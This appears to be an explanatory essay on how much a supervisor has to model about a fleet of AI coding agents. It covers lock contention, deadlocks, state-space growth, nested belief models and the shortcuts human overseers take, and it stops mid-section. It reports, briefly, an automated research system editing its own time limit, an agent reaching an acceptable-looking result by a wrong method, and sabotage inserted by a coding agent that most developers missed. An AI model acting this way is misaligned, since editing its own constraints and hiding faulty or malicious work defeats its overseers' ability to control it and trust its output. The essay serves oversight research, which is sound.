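# How much a supervising agent should model about the agents it oversees

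## What does a supervisor's model of its agents consist of?

A supervisor is an agent, artificial or human, that watches other agents and can intervene in what they do. An air traffic controller is a supervisor, and so is a programmer running several AI coding tools in separate windows. A fleet is the set of agents that one supervisor oversees at the same time. Most current interest in agents concerns programs that run on language models. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) distinguishes these from ordinary software: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". An agent in Foster's sense has a goal, a memory, a set of possible actions and observations, and a generator that works out what to do. Because the generator does this while the agent runs, nobody can check the plan beforehand.

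Foster describes the person in charge moving from giving commands to supervising, which involves monitoring, stepping in when necessary, and dividing limited attention among many agents, since one supervisor cannot review every decision a fleet makes. Adomaitis, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, describes a colleague who can have seven agent terminals open at once. This works to some extent, but the colleague cannot see from the terminals how the agents relate to one another or how one agent's decision affects another's work. Adomaitis asks what the human needs to see, when, and at what level of abstraction.

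A supervisor's model of its agents consists of whatever it represents about them and uses to predict, judge or correct them. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) defines a model of another agent as a function that takes part of the observed history and returns a prediction about a property of interest, such as the agent's next action, its goal or the class of behaviour it belongs to. The function may be held in a program, a language model's context window or a person's mind.

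A model's level of abstraction determines which differences between situations it keeps. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) writes this as a function φ : S → S_φ, which maps each true state s to an abstract state φ(s). If φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) for two different states, the model treats them as the same, and a supervisor can't tell them apart by reasoning from the model alone. A coarse model merges many situations in this way.

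### An example: twenty coding agents

Twenty coding agents work on one software project. At any moment, each is in one of five states: planning, calling a language model, running tests, waiting, or finished. Together they may make 600 model calls a minute. They share two locks, one for merging code into the common codebase and one for the test database. The supervisor can leave an agent alone, slow it down, or restart it.

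The call quota is the simplest source of trouble. It can lead to resource contention, which is competition between agents for something limited that they share. An equal split of 600 calls a minute gives each of twenty agents 30. If the agents average 25 calls, they use 500 and the quota looks ample. If all twenty need 40 in the same minute, demand reaches 800 and the provider rejects 200 calls, even though no agent has done anything wrong.

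*HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case in which eleven Claude Code agents shared a single API key and three died, two from connection resets and one from a gateway error. Each of the three had already used about 45,000 tokens (the word fragments by which providers measure language model usage). The service had enough capacity to handle all eleven one after another, and *HiveMind* estimates that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented all three deaths. In simulations with a mock service that allowed 50 requests a minute, five uncoordinated agents all finished, but ten all failed. The simulations probably exaggerate how sharply failures rise with fleet size, because the simulated agents die at the first error they cannot recover from. Still, the results suggest that a small increase in fleet size can turn contention from harmless to ruinous.

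A lock gives one agent exclusive use of something until that agent releases it, and any other agent that requests it has to wait. The merge lock is useful because two agents that merge at the same moment can spoil each other's changes, but a slow holder delays every agent waiting to merge. *CoAgent* (Lyu and Zhang, 2026) points out that a single transaction by a language-model agent spans minutes of inference, so a lock that an ordinary program would hold for milliseconds blocks the other agents for minutes. If each merge takes three minutes, the fleet can complete at most twenty merges an hour, one per agent, and adding agents only lengthens the queue. Cursor, the company behind the code editor of that name, saw a similar slowdown when its agents coordinated through a shared file with a lock on it. Twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three and spent most of their time waiting.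 Some held the lock for too long or failed to release it.

Waiting in a queue ends eventually. A deadlock does not: it is a standstill in which each agent waits for something that another holds. Suppose agent 3 holds the merge lock and requests the test database, to check the code it is merging, while agent 8 holds the test database and requests the merge lock, to merge the fix it has just tested. Neither will ever move. Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani (1971), in *System Deadlocks*, list four conditions that must all hold for this to happen, and the example meets each of them:

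- Mutual exclusion: only one agent at a time can hold each lock.
- Wait for: each agent keeps the lock it has while it waits for the other.
- No preemption: nobody takes a lock away from its holder.
- Circular wait: agent 3 waits for agent 8, which waits for agent 3.

The deadlock cannot occur if any one of the conditions is removed. For instance, if every agent had to take the merge lock before the database lock, a circular wait could not form. The supervisor's restart instead removes the no-preemption condition by taking the lock away from the agent, provided that the restart really does release it, but the agent loses its unsaved work. Coffman and colleagues also note that a deadlock can arise even when no single task needs more than the system has, as happens here, where there are two locks and each agent needs only those two.

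Language-model agents do fall into this trap. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) had five of them play the dining philosophers, a classic puzzle in which each player sits between two forks and needs both to eat. When all five acted at once and could not talk, the share of episodes ending in deadlock ranged from 25% (GPT-5.2) to 90% (Gemini 2.5 Flash), compared with 13% for players that chose legal moves at random. These rates are for models from 2025, and they overstate how often a strict circular wait occurred because they include episodes that ran out of time. Changing only the rule of access eliminated Gemini's deadlocks. When even-numbered players were told to reach for the right fork first and odd-numbered players for the left, it had none in twenty episodes.

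### What the supervisor observes, represents and can do

A supervisor of the twenty agents might observe the time of every model call, the processes running on the machine, and the table of who holds which lock. It might also keep each agent's trace, the recorded sequence of its inputs, outputs and actions. The supervisor's model is what it infers from these observations, and might be a table that gives each agent one of the five state labels. The "planning" label is hard to assign because an agent that makes no calls and runs no tests may be planning or may have hung.

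So the model can leave out information the supervisor has, such as a full trace that nobody reads, and include guesses about an agent's hidden state, which the supervisor can't observe directly. Kaminka and Tambe (2011), in *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring*, which first appeared in 2000, contrast two ways of learning that hidden state. The agents can report it themselves, which requires fast, reliable and secure channels. Or the monitor can infer it from visible behaviour, a technique known as plan recognition, which needs no cooperation from the agents but leaves the monitor with several hypotheses that fit the same behaviour.

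*MemMux* (Muku, 2026) describes a program that hosts coding agents on one machine and manages their memory. The program separates the three layers unusually cleanly. Once a second, it observes every process the agents have started. It represents these as one memory figure per agent and a list of that agent's processes. It can act by refusing to start an agent that will not fit, putting an idle one to sleep, restarting the largest, or terminating one after saving a record of its uncommitted work. Muku compared MemMux with tmux, a common tool for keeping many terminal sessions open. An external sampler could assign memory to the right agent under either tool, but tmux itself does not give the operator that figure. With twelve simulated agents and a budget of 7,500 MiB, MemMux peaked at 7,479 MiB, whereas under tmux the agents filled the machine's roughly 15 GiB of memory and spilled about 2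 GiB onto disk. MemMux stayed within budget by running about five agents at a time, and Muku did not measure how much longer the whole job took.

### Four choices that fix the level of detail

**Which agents to represent.** The supervisor can keep a row for each of the twenty agents, rows only for those that hold a lock, or no rows and a single count of the fleet's calls per minute. Kaminka and Tambe assume that limits on bandwidth and computation rule out monitoring every agent fully all the time, and they call the question of how much monitoring is enough the monitoring selectivity problem.

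**Which features of each.** The five labels leave out a lot, such as which file an agent is editing and how far it has got. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how leaving out detail can make prediction harder. In its example, one of two states, 2a and 2b, leads to state 3 and the other to state 4. If 2a and 2b are merged, the process loses the Markov property, meaning that the present state is no longer enough to predict the next one, which now also depends on how the system arrived. The label "waiting" has the same problem. An agent waiting for the call quota will move again within a minute or so and a deadlocked agent will not, but both have the same entry in the table.

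Some features worth recording do not belong to any one agent. The joint state is the states of all the agents taken together, including who waits for whom. Albrecht and Stone describe the shortcut of treating agents as independent, so that the probability of two actions together is the product of their separate probabilities: P(a_j, a_k | H) = P(a_j | H) · P(a_k | H), where H is the history so far. This may be accurate enough for agents on unrelated projects, but it is false for agents 3 and 8, because if one takes the merge lock, the other cannot. Modeling the full joint state would account for such dependencies, but the number of joint states grows very fast with the number of agents.

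**How deeply to model the agents' beliefs about one another.** *Learning Nested Agent Models in an Information Economy* sorts agents by level. A 0-level agent has no models of others and learns directly which action works best in each situation. A 1-level agent predicts each of the others' likely actions from the situation, without modeling their reasoning. A 2-level agent treats the others as having models too, so its prediction of what agent 5 will do depends on what agent 5 expects agent 9 to do. A 1-level model is enough for a supervisor to notice that agent 5 usually merges once its tests pass, but the supervisor needs a 2-level model to notice that agent 5 is holding back because it expects agent 9 to merge first. Such cases are plausible, since Cursor's agents checked what the others were doing before they claimed a task. If the agents never look at each other, the extra level adds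 work without improving the supervisor's predictions.

**How often to update.** Muku sampled memory once a second. Measured use stayed only 21 MiB under the budget, and Muku concedes that a brief spike between two samples would have gone unseen. The finding that no memory spilled onto disk is more reliable, because spilled memory stays there long enough for the next sample to catch it. Similarly, when the twenty agents make 600 calls a minute, or ten a second, a burst can start and end between two checks. A deadlock lasts until somebody breaks it, so checking every few minutes will find it if the model has a place to record it. More frequent checks use more processor time, and the overhead rises with the number of agents. MemMux's monitoring used about 0.6% of processor time with one agent and 2.7% with ten, above Muku's 2% target.

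The number of values a supervisor has to process depends on how many agents it tracks, how many features it records for each, and how often it reads them. Five features of twenty agents, read once a second, come to 6,000 values a minute. Two features of the four agents nearest to a lock, read every ten seconds, come to 48. A program can easily process 6,000 values a minute, but a person certainly can't, and a language model that has to read and reason about each value would struggle to keep up.

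### Bits and entropy

Counting values is a crude way to measure detail, because some values are nearly always the same and tell the supervisor little. Information theory has a better unit. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. More generally, an answer that had probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a surprising answer carries more than an expected one. Entropy is the average over the possible answers, each weighted by its probability. For a yes/no signal in which "yes" has probability p, it is

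H(p) = p · log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) · log₂(1/(1 − p)).

The signal "is this agent waiting?" carries H(0.5) = 1 bit if the agent is equally likely to be waiting or not. If agents wait only a tenth of the time, a "yes" carries 3.32 bits and a "no" only 0.152, so the average is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.152 = 0.469 bits. Twenty such signals, one per agent, carry at most 9.4 bits in total. They carry less if the agents tend to wait together, as they do when they queue for the same lock, because knowing whether one agent is waiting then helps to predict whether the others are. The full five-way label carries log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits per agent if all five states are equally likely, and less otherwise.

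Entropy measures how unpredictable a signal is, not how much it matters. A signal for "this agent is in a deadlock" might be "no" 999 times in a thousand. Its entropy would be about 0.011 bits, but it may still be the one signal the supervisor cannot do without.

### The trade-off

A supervisor has to observe, store and refresh every distinction it keeps. Above all, it has to attend to each one, and its attention is limited. If it reads all twenty traces in full, it may reach agent 17 long after agent 17 has gone wrong. But when it drops a distinction, it records two situations the same way, even if they call for different moves. For example, a supervisor that keeps only a count will record "two agents waiting" whether agents 3 and 8 are in a queue that will clear by itself or in a deadlock that only a restart will break.

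## Why can a supervisor not model every agent in full?

A supervisor that tracked the joint state of the fleet could tell a queue from a deadlock. Recording that state takes little space. A row of twenty labels, one per agent, takes at most 47 bits, and recording which agent holds each lock adds fewer than ten more. Predicting or planning is harder, because the supervisor then needs an entry for every row that might occur, giving how likely that row is, what tends to follow it, or which move to make.

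### The number of joint states

Each of the twenty agents can be in any of five states, so there are 5^20, or about 95 trillion, joint states. A table with one eight-byte number for each would fill about 763 terabytes, and a program that revised a billion entries a second would need more than 26 hours to revise them all once. The supervisor also couldn't fill the table from experience, because a fleet that moved to a new joint state ten times a second would take about 300,000 years to visit them all.

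These figures still leave out who waits for whom. If the supervisor splits "waiting" according to what the agent waits for (the call quota, the merge lock or the test database), each agent has seven possible labels. Twenty agents then have 7^20, or about 80 quadrillion, possible combinations, more than 800 times as many as without the split. Many of these can never happen, and a sensible program would store only those it has observed, but a rare deadlock may well be one it has not observed yet.

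One way to shrink the table is to track only how many agents are in each state, not which ones. This works under a condition that *Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (2015) calls frame-action anonymity, where a "frame" is roughly an agent's kind. Its example is a protest, whose intensity depends on its previous intensity and on how many peaceful and disruptive protesters arrive, but not on who they are. Firefighting has the same structure in *Scalable Decision-Theoretic Planning in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems* (2019), since any k similar agents have the same effect on the fire. The number of possible counts grows polynomially with the number of agents, while the number of joint actions grows exponentially.

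For the coding agents, the sum works like this. Put the twenty agents in a row and insert four dividers to separate the five states. The row has 24 places, and choosing four of them for the dividers fixes how many agents are in each state:

C(24, 4) = (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 10,626.

A program can easily handle 10,626 entries. For the call quota, knowing how many agents are in each state is also nearly enough, because the load on the provider depends on how many agents are calling and hardly at all on which ones. For the locks, a supervisor with only these counts would not know which agent to restart. If ten agents are calling a model, four are planning, three are running tests, two are waiting and one has finished, about 2.3 billion different joint states fit the counts, and the two waiting agents could be any of 190 pairs.

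Another way is to keep the agents' identities but drop the connections between them. Twenty separate models, each with a probability for each of five states, need only 100 entries. Suppose agents 3 and 8 each spend a tenth of their time waiting. Treating them as independent gives a 1% chance (0.1 × 0.1) that both are waiting. The 100 entries would be the same if the agents waited only for each other, in a deadlock, which would make the true chance 10%, or if they never waited at the same time, which would make it zero.

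| What the supervisor keeps | Entries for 20 agents | Entries for 40 agents | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every joint state | about 95 trillion | about 9 × 10^27 | nothing that the five labels record |
| The number of agents in each state | 10,626 | 135,751 | which agent is in which state |
| A separate model of each agent | 100 | 200 | every connection between agents |

The top row shows how much a model requires if it must answer any question about the labels. A supervisor with only one question may need much less. For example, an algorithm that follows which agent is waiting for which can find a deadlock without searching through the trillions of combinations.

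### Beliefs about beliefs

None of these figures includes what the agents believe. A coding agent acts on what is in its context window, which may be out of date. Agent 9 may have read the task list four minutes ago and still believe a task is free, even though agent 5 has since claimed it. To foresee the duplicated work, the supervisor has to represent agent 9's belief as well as the facts.

Twenty agents have twenty beliefs about a single yes/no fact, such as whether the merge lock is free. Each agent also has a belief about what each of the other nineteen believes, which adds 380 more. The next level ("agent 5 thinks that agent 9 thinks that agent 3 thinks the lock is free") adds 7,220. A program could store a best guess for each belief, but the supervisor can't observe beliefs, so it needs probabilities over their combinations. The twenty beliefs about the lock can combine in about a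 million ways, and the 380 beliefs about other agents' beliefs can combine in 2^380 ways, a number with 115 digits.

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) is the best-known formal treatment. It extends the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which models an agent that can't see the true state of the world. The agent assigns a probability to every possible state and revises these probabilities after each action and observation. In the interactive version, the state includes models of the other agents as well as the physical world. A level 0 agent treats whatever the others do as noise, and an agent at any higher level has beliefs about lower-level models of the others.

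If the modeler considers M possible models at each level and goes l levels deep, it must solve on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level and three levels, that is a thousand POMDPs for just one other agent, and no efficient general method is known for solving them. The number of combinations multiplies with each added agent, so ten candidate models for each of twenty coding agents give 10^20 combinations, not counting the possible states of the environment, such as its locks.

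An agent that modeled the others perfectly would have to model their models of itself, which contain its models of them, and so on without end. Every agent therefore has to stop at some finite level. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare the impossibility of perfect modeling to the halting problem, where it has been proved that no program can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. An agent that stops at one level may fail to predict another that reasons a level deeper.

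A supervisor that stays at level 0 treats the agents' effects on one another as noise. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi show how this can lead to worse decisions in a small game. A player faces two doors, one hiding a reward of 10 and the other a tiger that carries a penalty of 100. The player can accept a penalty of 1 to listen for growls, which point to the correct door 85% of the time. A second player may open a door in the meantime, which makes the tiger's position random again. If the first player treats the second as noise, it has to discount every growl it has already heard. A player with an explicit model can work out when the other probably opened a door, partly from the sound of creaking, and discount earlier growls only then. Solutions with explicit models were never worse and usually better, but this doesn't establish how many levels are worth modelling.

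The usual way to reduce the computation is sampling, in which the supervisor keeps a few hundred guesses about the whole situation instead of a complete table of possibilities. *Learning from Humans as an I-POMDP* (2012) proposes this because computation grows exponentially with the depth of nesting, the number of steps planned ahead and the complexity of the state space. According to the paper, computation is still likely to be a major problem even with sampling, though one worth tackling. Sampling can also miss rare problems that matter to a supervisor. If the fleet has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being in a deadlock, a random sample of 200 guesses will contain no deadlock about 82% of the time.

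### Agents abler than their supervisor

A faster computer would ease all of these limits somewhat, but it would help less when an agent is more capable than its supervisor. The novelist Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that extrapolation fails when writers invent a mind greater than their own.

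*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, argues this point using Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move in any position, you could make the same moves and play as well as it did. You don't play that well, so you can't predict all its moves. Deep Blue's programmers therefore gave up the ability to foresee its moves when they built a machine that played better than they did.

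The argument applies only in domains too complicated for perfect play, a condition stated in *Vinge's Principle* on Arbital, a site of explanatory articles on AI alignment. In noughts and crosses, an adult can predict a perfect player because both know the best moves. Arbital also carries a reader's objection that a person could in principle predict every move Deep Blue makes by carrying out its computations on paper, though far too slowly. This seems right, so the argument is about what a predictor can do in the time available, which is what matters for a supervisor. A supervisor could run a second copy of each coding agent to predict what it will do, but this would double the cost of running the fleet, and a language model that picks its words partly at random may choose differently the second time.

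A supervisor that fails to predict an agent's actions learns little from this about whether the agent is good at its job. According to Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an agent might surprise people by searching among options that they handle badly, while being less competent overall.

The standard reply to Vinge's argument is that the results of a more capable agent's actions may be easier to predict than the actions themselves. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a visitor to an unfamiliar city whose friend drives them to the airport. The visitor can't predict the turns but is very confident they will arrive. Similarly, a weak chess player who can't guess Kasparov's next move can still bet on him to win.

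A supervisor that models an able agent only as a set of action frequencies leaves out the most useful thing about it, which is the agent's goal and how good it is at achieving it. A thought experiment on LessWrong involves a player called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random according to the probabilities that an observer would assign to Deep Blue's next move. The observer therefore has the same expectations about each player's next move, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A surprising move from Deep Blue suggests a strong move that the observer overlooked, while one from RandomBlue suggests a blunder.

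One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objects that it is unremarkable to predict an agent's results without predicting its actions. Anyone can predict that a thermostat set to 20°C will keep a room at 20°C without predicting when the heating will switch on, because the thermostat turns it on and off as needed to hold that temperature. The objection makes the method more widely useful, because a supervisor can use it for simple agents too.

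The reply helps a supervisor only to the extent that the supervisor knows the agent's goal. Yudkowsky acknowledges this dependence in the case of Kasparov, where the rules of chess supply the goal. The supervisor of a coding agent knows what instruction it gave, but the agent may be pursuing something else. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report based partly on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, gives the example of an automated research system built by the company Sakana AI. When its experiments ran over their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have shortened the experiments.

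An agent may also reach an acceptable result by an unacceptable method. The laboratory asked an agent to average the speeds of a group of fruit flies with a light on and with it off. The agent used one fly's speed for the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted error. Only a review of the agent's steps revealed the mistake.

A fleet is also harder to model because results that are predictable for each agent alone may not be possible together. Knowing that Deep Blue plays to win doesn't let us predict which side would win if it played a copy of itself. Similarly, a supervisor may be sure, correctly, that agent 3 and agent 8 are each capable of merging their work, even though the two are deadlocked.

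Some researchers have tried to work out how one agent can rationally trust another whose actions it can't predict. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* defines its title term as reasoning about an agent at a more abstract level, without knowing exactly what it will do. Deep Blue's programmers did something like it when they studied how the program searched through possible games and concluded that it was trying to win. In the formal work, the other agent's actions can appear only inside quantifiers, that is, in statements about all actions of a certain kind. An example is "Whatever command agent 12 runs, the sandbox keeps it away from the customer database." The supervisor can check this by examining the sandbox, without predicting any of the agent's commands.

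The theory of this kind of abstract reasoning is not yet well developed. *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) announcement of a paper by Fallenstein and Soares, explains that expected utility maximization, the usual model of a rational agent, does not capture it. Fallenstein and Soares therefore reviewed work on agents that trust their successors on the basis of formal proofs, though they doubted that real agents would ever rely on proofs alone. The proof-based approach is limited by Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent proof system can't certify in general that whatever it proves is true, so an agent can't easily justify trusting a successor that reasons as it does. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results for agents that maximize expected utility instead, for which probabilistic reasoning avoids that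 obstacle.

### What people do when the record is too long

Human supervisors run out of attention long before they reach 95 trillion states. Passi and Singh describe a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five specialized agents, was asked which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to find the answer, producing a log of 7,230 words. Reading the log to check it would take half an hour at an ordinary speed of 238 words a minute.

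*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of coding agents producing 34 to 47 tokens of text a second. An adult reads about 5.3 tokens a second, so it would take 128 to 177 people to read the output of twenty agents writing without pause. Agents do pause to run tests or wait for locks, but code also takes longer to read than the ordinary prose on which the reading figure is based.

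Long and colleagues interviewed 14 researchers and developers at Microsoft Research, their own organization, who regularly run several coding agents in parallel. Participants most often ran three sessions at once. Their maximums ranged from three to eight, except for one person who had handed small, isolated issues to 20 sessions in the cloud. Even with this few agents, people missed ones that had stalled or needed an answer, and lost track of which session was working on what. The researchers then built a tool with a planning page, a log and a dashboard, and tested it on 16 developers, who each worked both with and without it. With the tool, developers completed tickets 63% faster in short tasks and supervised about one more agent at peak. They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents. A better summary seems to help people follow what agents are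 doing more than it helps them judge or correct the work.

Most supervisors respond to the volume by not reading it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never went looking for its reasoning. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. When they reviewed finished work, they relied on four shortcuts:

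- They took the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They ran an eye over the output, the agent's explanations or its summary of changes.
- They trusted the agent in areas they did not know themselves.

One developer did read and approve every line, because colleagues would have to make decisions that depended on knowing exactly how the code behaved. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the researchers' own company. The participants mostly gave their agents small tasks, which made it fairly safe to skip the monitoring. With longer tasks there is more to read and more that can go wrong before anyone looks.

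In a larger and more recent study, *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found similar habits. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, 42.1% said they sometimes reduce or skip their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. When an agent asked for permission to act, 33.6% skimmed the request and 20.6% approved by default, although 47.7% believed they read requests carefully. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, and people probably understate how often they skip a check. About half (50.5%) also set limits before the agent starts, such as directories it may not touch, so they have less to predict or read.

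Reading less can be harmful. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with over 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even when a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), argues that people who rely on automation gradually lose the skills and alertness they need to supervise it. Its evidence comes largely from other kinds of automation and early studies of AI use, so it doesn't establish how fast this happens to people who supervise coding agents.

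All of these studies concern human supervisors. A program does not tire of approving requests, and a language model reads far faster than a person, though a long trace may impair its judgement too. But any supervisor that copied the developers' shortcuts could miss problems between agents, because a plan or a test result usually describes the work of one agent. Agents 3 and 8 could each have a sensible plan and passing tests and still be deadlocked. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had this trouble when several agents worked at once, and said of the sub-agents' activity that "honestly, you can't really perceive that".

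## Which failures does a coarse model miss?

Every practical supervisor merges some situations, and it then misses any failure that looks like ordinary work after the merging.

### Twenty small increases

Suppose the supervisor of the twenty coding agents tracks each agent's call rate and sets an alarm at 45 calls a minute. Each agent normally makes 25, or 500 across the fleet. Then the model provider slows down, some calls time out, and the agents resend them. If 37.5% of attempts fail, an agent averages 1 / (1 − 0.375) = 1.6 attempts for each answer, so its 25 calls become 40. The fleet now sends 800 calls a minute against a quota of 600, but the alarm doesn't go off because no agent has passed 45.

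If the provider accepts 600 of the 800 calls and 37.5% of those time out, the fleet gets 375 answers a minute, but it needs 500 to work at its usual pace. The agents then resend the 200 rejected calls along with those that timed out, which adds to the load.

No per-agent threshold solves the problem, because whether 40 calls from one agent are harmless depends on what the other nineteen are doing. An alarm at 30 would catch every breach, since twenty agents can't together exceed 600 calls unless at least one of them exceeds 30. But it would also go off whenever a single agent had a busy minute, even though one agent could make 125 calls before the fleet reached its quota if the other nineteen were at 25. Raising the alarm to 125 to avoid those false alarms would make it miss the retries.

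A supervisor that tracks the fleet's total needs only one number, and an alarm at 600 catches the breach at once. But the total misses other things:

| Situation | Highest rate of any agent | Fleet total | Alarm at 45 per agent | Alarm at 600 in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal work | 25 | 500 | silent | silent |
| All twenty agents retry | 40 | 800 | silent | rings |
| Agent 12 is stuck in a loop | 100 | 575 | rings | silent |
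| Agents 3 and 8 are deadlocked | 25 | 450 | silent | silent |

In the third row, agent 12 wastes a sixth of the quota while the total stays within bounds. If its loop sped up to 325 calls a minute, the total would reach 800, the same as when all twenty agents retry. A supervisor that has only the total can't distinguish these two cases, which need different responses. It should slow every agent down if they are all retrying, but restart agent 12 if that agent is looping, because slowing the whole fleet would only delay the nineteen agents that are working normally.

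Keeping both alarms requires 21 numbers and catches the retries and the loop. Both alarms miss the deadlock, because deadlocked agents make no calls and traffic falls to 450, the same level it would reach if two agents were running tests.

### Two agents waiting

A supervisor that only counts how many agents are in each state can't distinguish a deadlock from a queue. It records "two waiting" whether agents 3 and 8 are deadlocked or both in line for the merge lock behind agent 12.

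The count also doesn't reveal the deadlock as time passes. If each of the other eighteen agents requests the merge lock once an hour, three more will join the line in the next ten minutes, on average, just as they might on a busy afternoon. The supervisor could time how long each agent has waited, but long waits can be normal. If a merge takes three minutes and nineteen agents are in line behind the one that is merging, the last of them waits 57 minutes with nothing wrong. A time limit long enough to avoid mistaking a queue for a deadlock would therefore let a real deadlock run for almost an hour, and by then most of the fleet would be stuck behind it.

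A record of who holds and who has requested each lock reveals the deadlock immediately, because it shows a loop in which agents 3 and 8 are each waiting for a lock the other holds. *SyncPlan* (2026) finds deadlocks among language-model agents by searching for such loops.

An alarm based on a coarse model depends only on the abstract state φ(s), so if φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), it rings in both situations or in neither. Adjusting the threshold or checking more often doesn't change that. Each coarse model's blind spot is therefore the set of situations it merges even though they call for different responses. A supervisor can identify its blind spot in advance by listing what its model merges, but it needs evidence from real fleets to know which of those situations will actually come up.

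### Retries, loops and misplaced blame

Retries can keep a fleet above its limit long after the original failure ends. *ContinuityBench* (2026) describes 100 clients that lose their main provider and all switch at once to a backup that allows 15 requests a minute. The backup accepts a handful and rejects the rest. If every rejected client waits exactly two seconds before retrying, they all return together, at nearly 3,000 requests a minute, and the limit never resets. Each client sends only one request every two seconds, so a supervisor looking at any one client would notice nothing unusual. Adding a random delay fixes this by spreading the retries out.

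One agent can also cause errors for all the others. *AgentRM* (Jianshu She, 2026), which reviewed issue reports from six agent frameworks, describes a report in which an agent's heartbeat (a routine signal that it is still running) went into a runaway loop. The loop made so many calls that the provider's rate limit hit every agent in the system. A supervisor that tracked only errors would have seen them in every agent and couldn't have told which one was responsible.

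Two other reports in the review bear on the five state labels. In one, sub-agents that had completed their tasks kept their execution slots for more than 11 minutes, and new requests queued behind them. The label "finished" would not distinguish these sub-agents from ones that had finished and released everything they held. In the other, background tasks filled all the slots and blocked a user's urgent message for over six hours, while the system might have looked productive because every slot was in use. All of She's examples come from a single framework, OpenClaw, and the review doesn't count how often each kind of failure occurs, so it shows that these failures happen to real users but not that they are common.

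Errors can also point to the wrong agent. *ToolSched* (Zou, Gu et al., 2026) studies agents that share one computer, each inside a container, an isolated environment that hides the others from it. When memory runs out, an agent whose command fails can't see why and may keep retrying, which adds to the load. The error may appear in one container because another took more than its share of memory.

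Zou and colleagues have each agent declare how much memory a command will need. When memory runs short, they look for the command responsible by computing (U − D) / T for each container, where U is the memory its command is using, D is the amount declared and T is the time the command has been running. Suppose agent 6 declared 500 MB for a build and is using 2,500 MB after 40 seconds. Its score is 2,000 / 40 = 50. Agent 14 declared 300 MB and is using 300 MB when its command fails, so its score is zero. The controller stops agent 6's build, even though agent 14 reported the error. A supervisor that recorded only each agent's errors would have restarted agent 14, and the shortage would have continued.

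Zou and colleagues used 75 programming tasks that their language model had completed within the time limit. When they started all 75 at once on a machine with 4 GB of memory, 11 failed. The tasks that succeeded used only 15% of the machine's memory on average, so a supervisor that tracked only average use would have seen plenty of spare memory. It would have missed the short peaks in demand, because averaging combines them with the quieter minutes around them.

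### The same model with different rules

A coarse model can also miss the rules that agents work under, as contention over locks shows. In their dining-philosophers tests, Hasan and BusiReddyGari varied the prompt, communication and group size for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had deadlocked in 90% of episodes.

The wording of the prompt mattered most. With a prompt that gave the rules but no goal, every episode ended in deadlock. When the prompt told each player to predict what its neighbours would do, the deadlock rate fell to 5%. It fell to zero when players had to wait a turn or two at random before grabbing a fork, and also when they had to pick up forks in a prescribed order. The group ate 0.73 meals a turn under the prescribed order, compared with 0.28 under random waiting and 0.15 with the original prompt. Each of these variants ran for only twenty episodes, so a result of zero is still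 compatible with a true deadlock rate of up to about 16%.

One round of messages before each move left the standstill rate at 87%, while three rounds brought it to zero. Giving the players a memory of recent turns made no detectable difference. Doubling the group to ten cut the rate to 10%, because a standstill requires every fork to be taken with nobody holding two, which is less likely with more players.

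A supervisor that recorded which language model each agent ran, and how capable it was, would have had the same entry for the fleet that nearly always deadlocked and the fleet that never did. One line about the order in which agents take locks would have been more useful for predicting this kind of failure than a detailed profile of each agent. However, the dining philosophers problem is a small puzzle, and the researchers tested these variations mainly on the model that did worst.

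The benchmark's deadlock measure also combines circular waits with unnecessary waiting. When the players took turns, most models never deadlocked, but Claude Opus 4.5 did in 60% of episodes. The logs contain few true circular waits. In the episodes counted as deadlocks, Claude chose to wait in about 36% of its moves, compared with 11% for Gemini, and time ran out. An ordering rule prevents circular waits, but it doesn't stop players from waiting when they could act. Hasan and BusiReddyGari suggest that a prompt discouraging waiting would probably help.

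### Fleets that are busy but get nowhere

In several of Cursor's failures with large fleets, the agents were active the whole time. Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) gives the company's account. At first, all agents had equal status and claimed tasks through a shared, locked file, which slowed twenty agents to the throughput of two or three.

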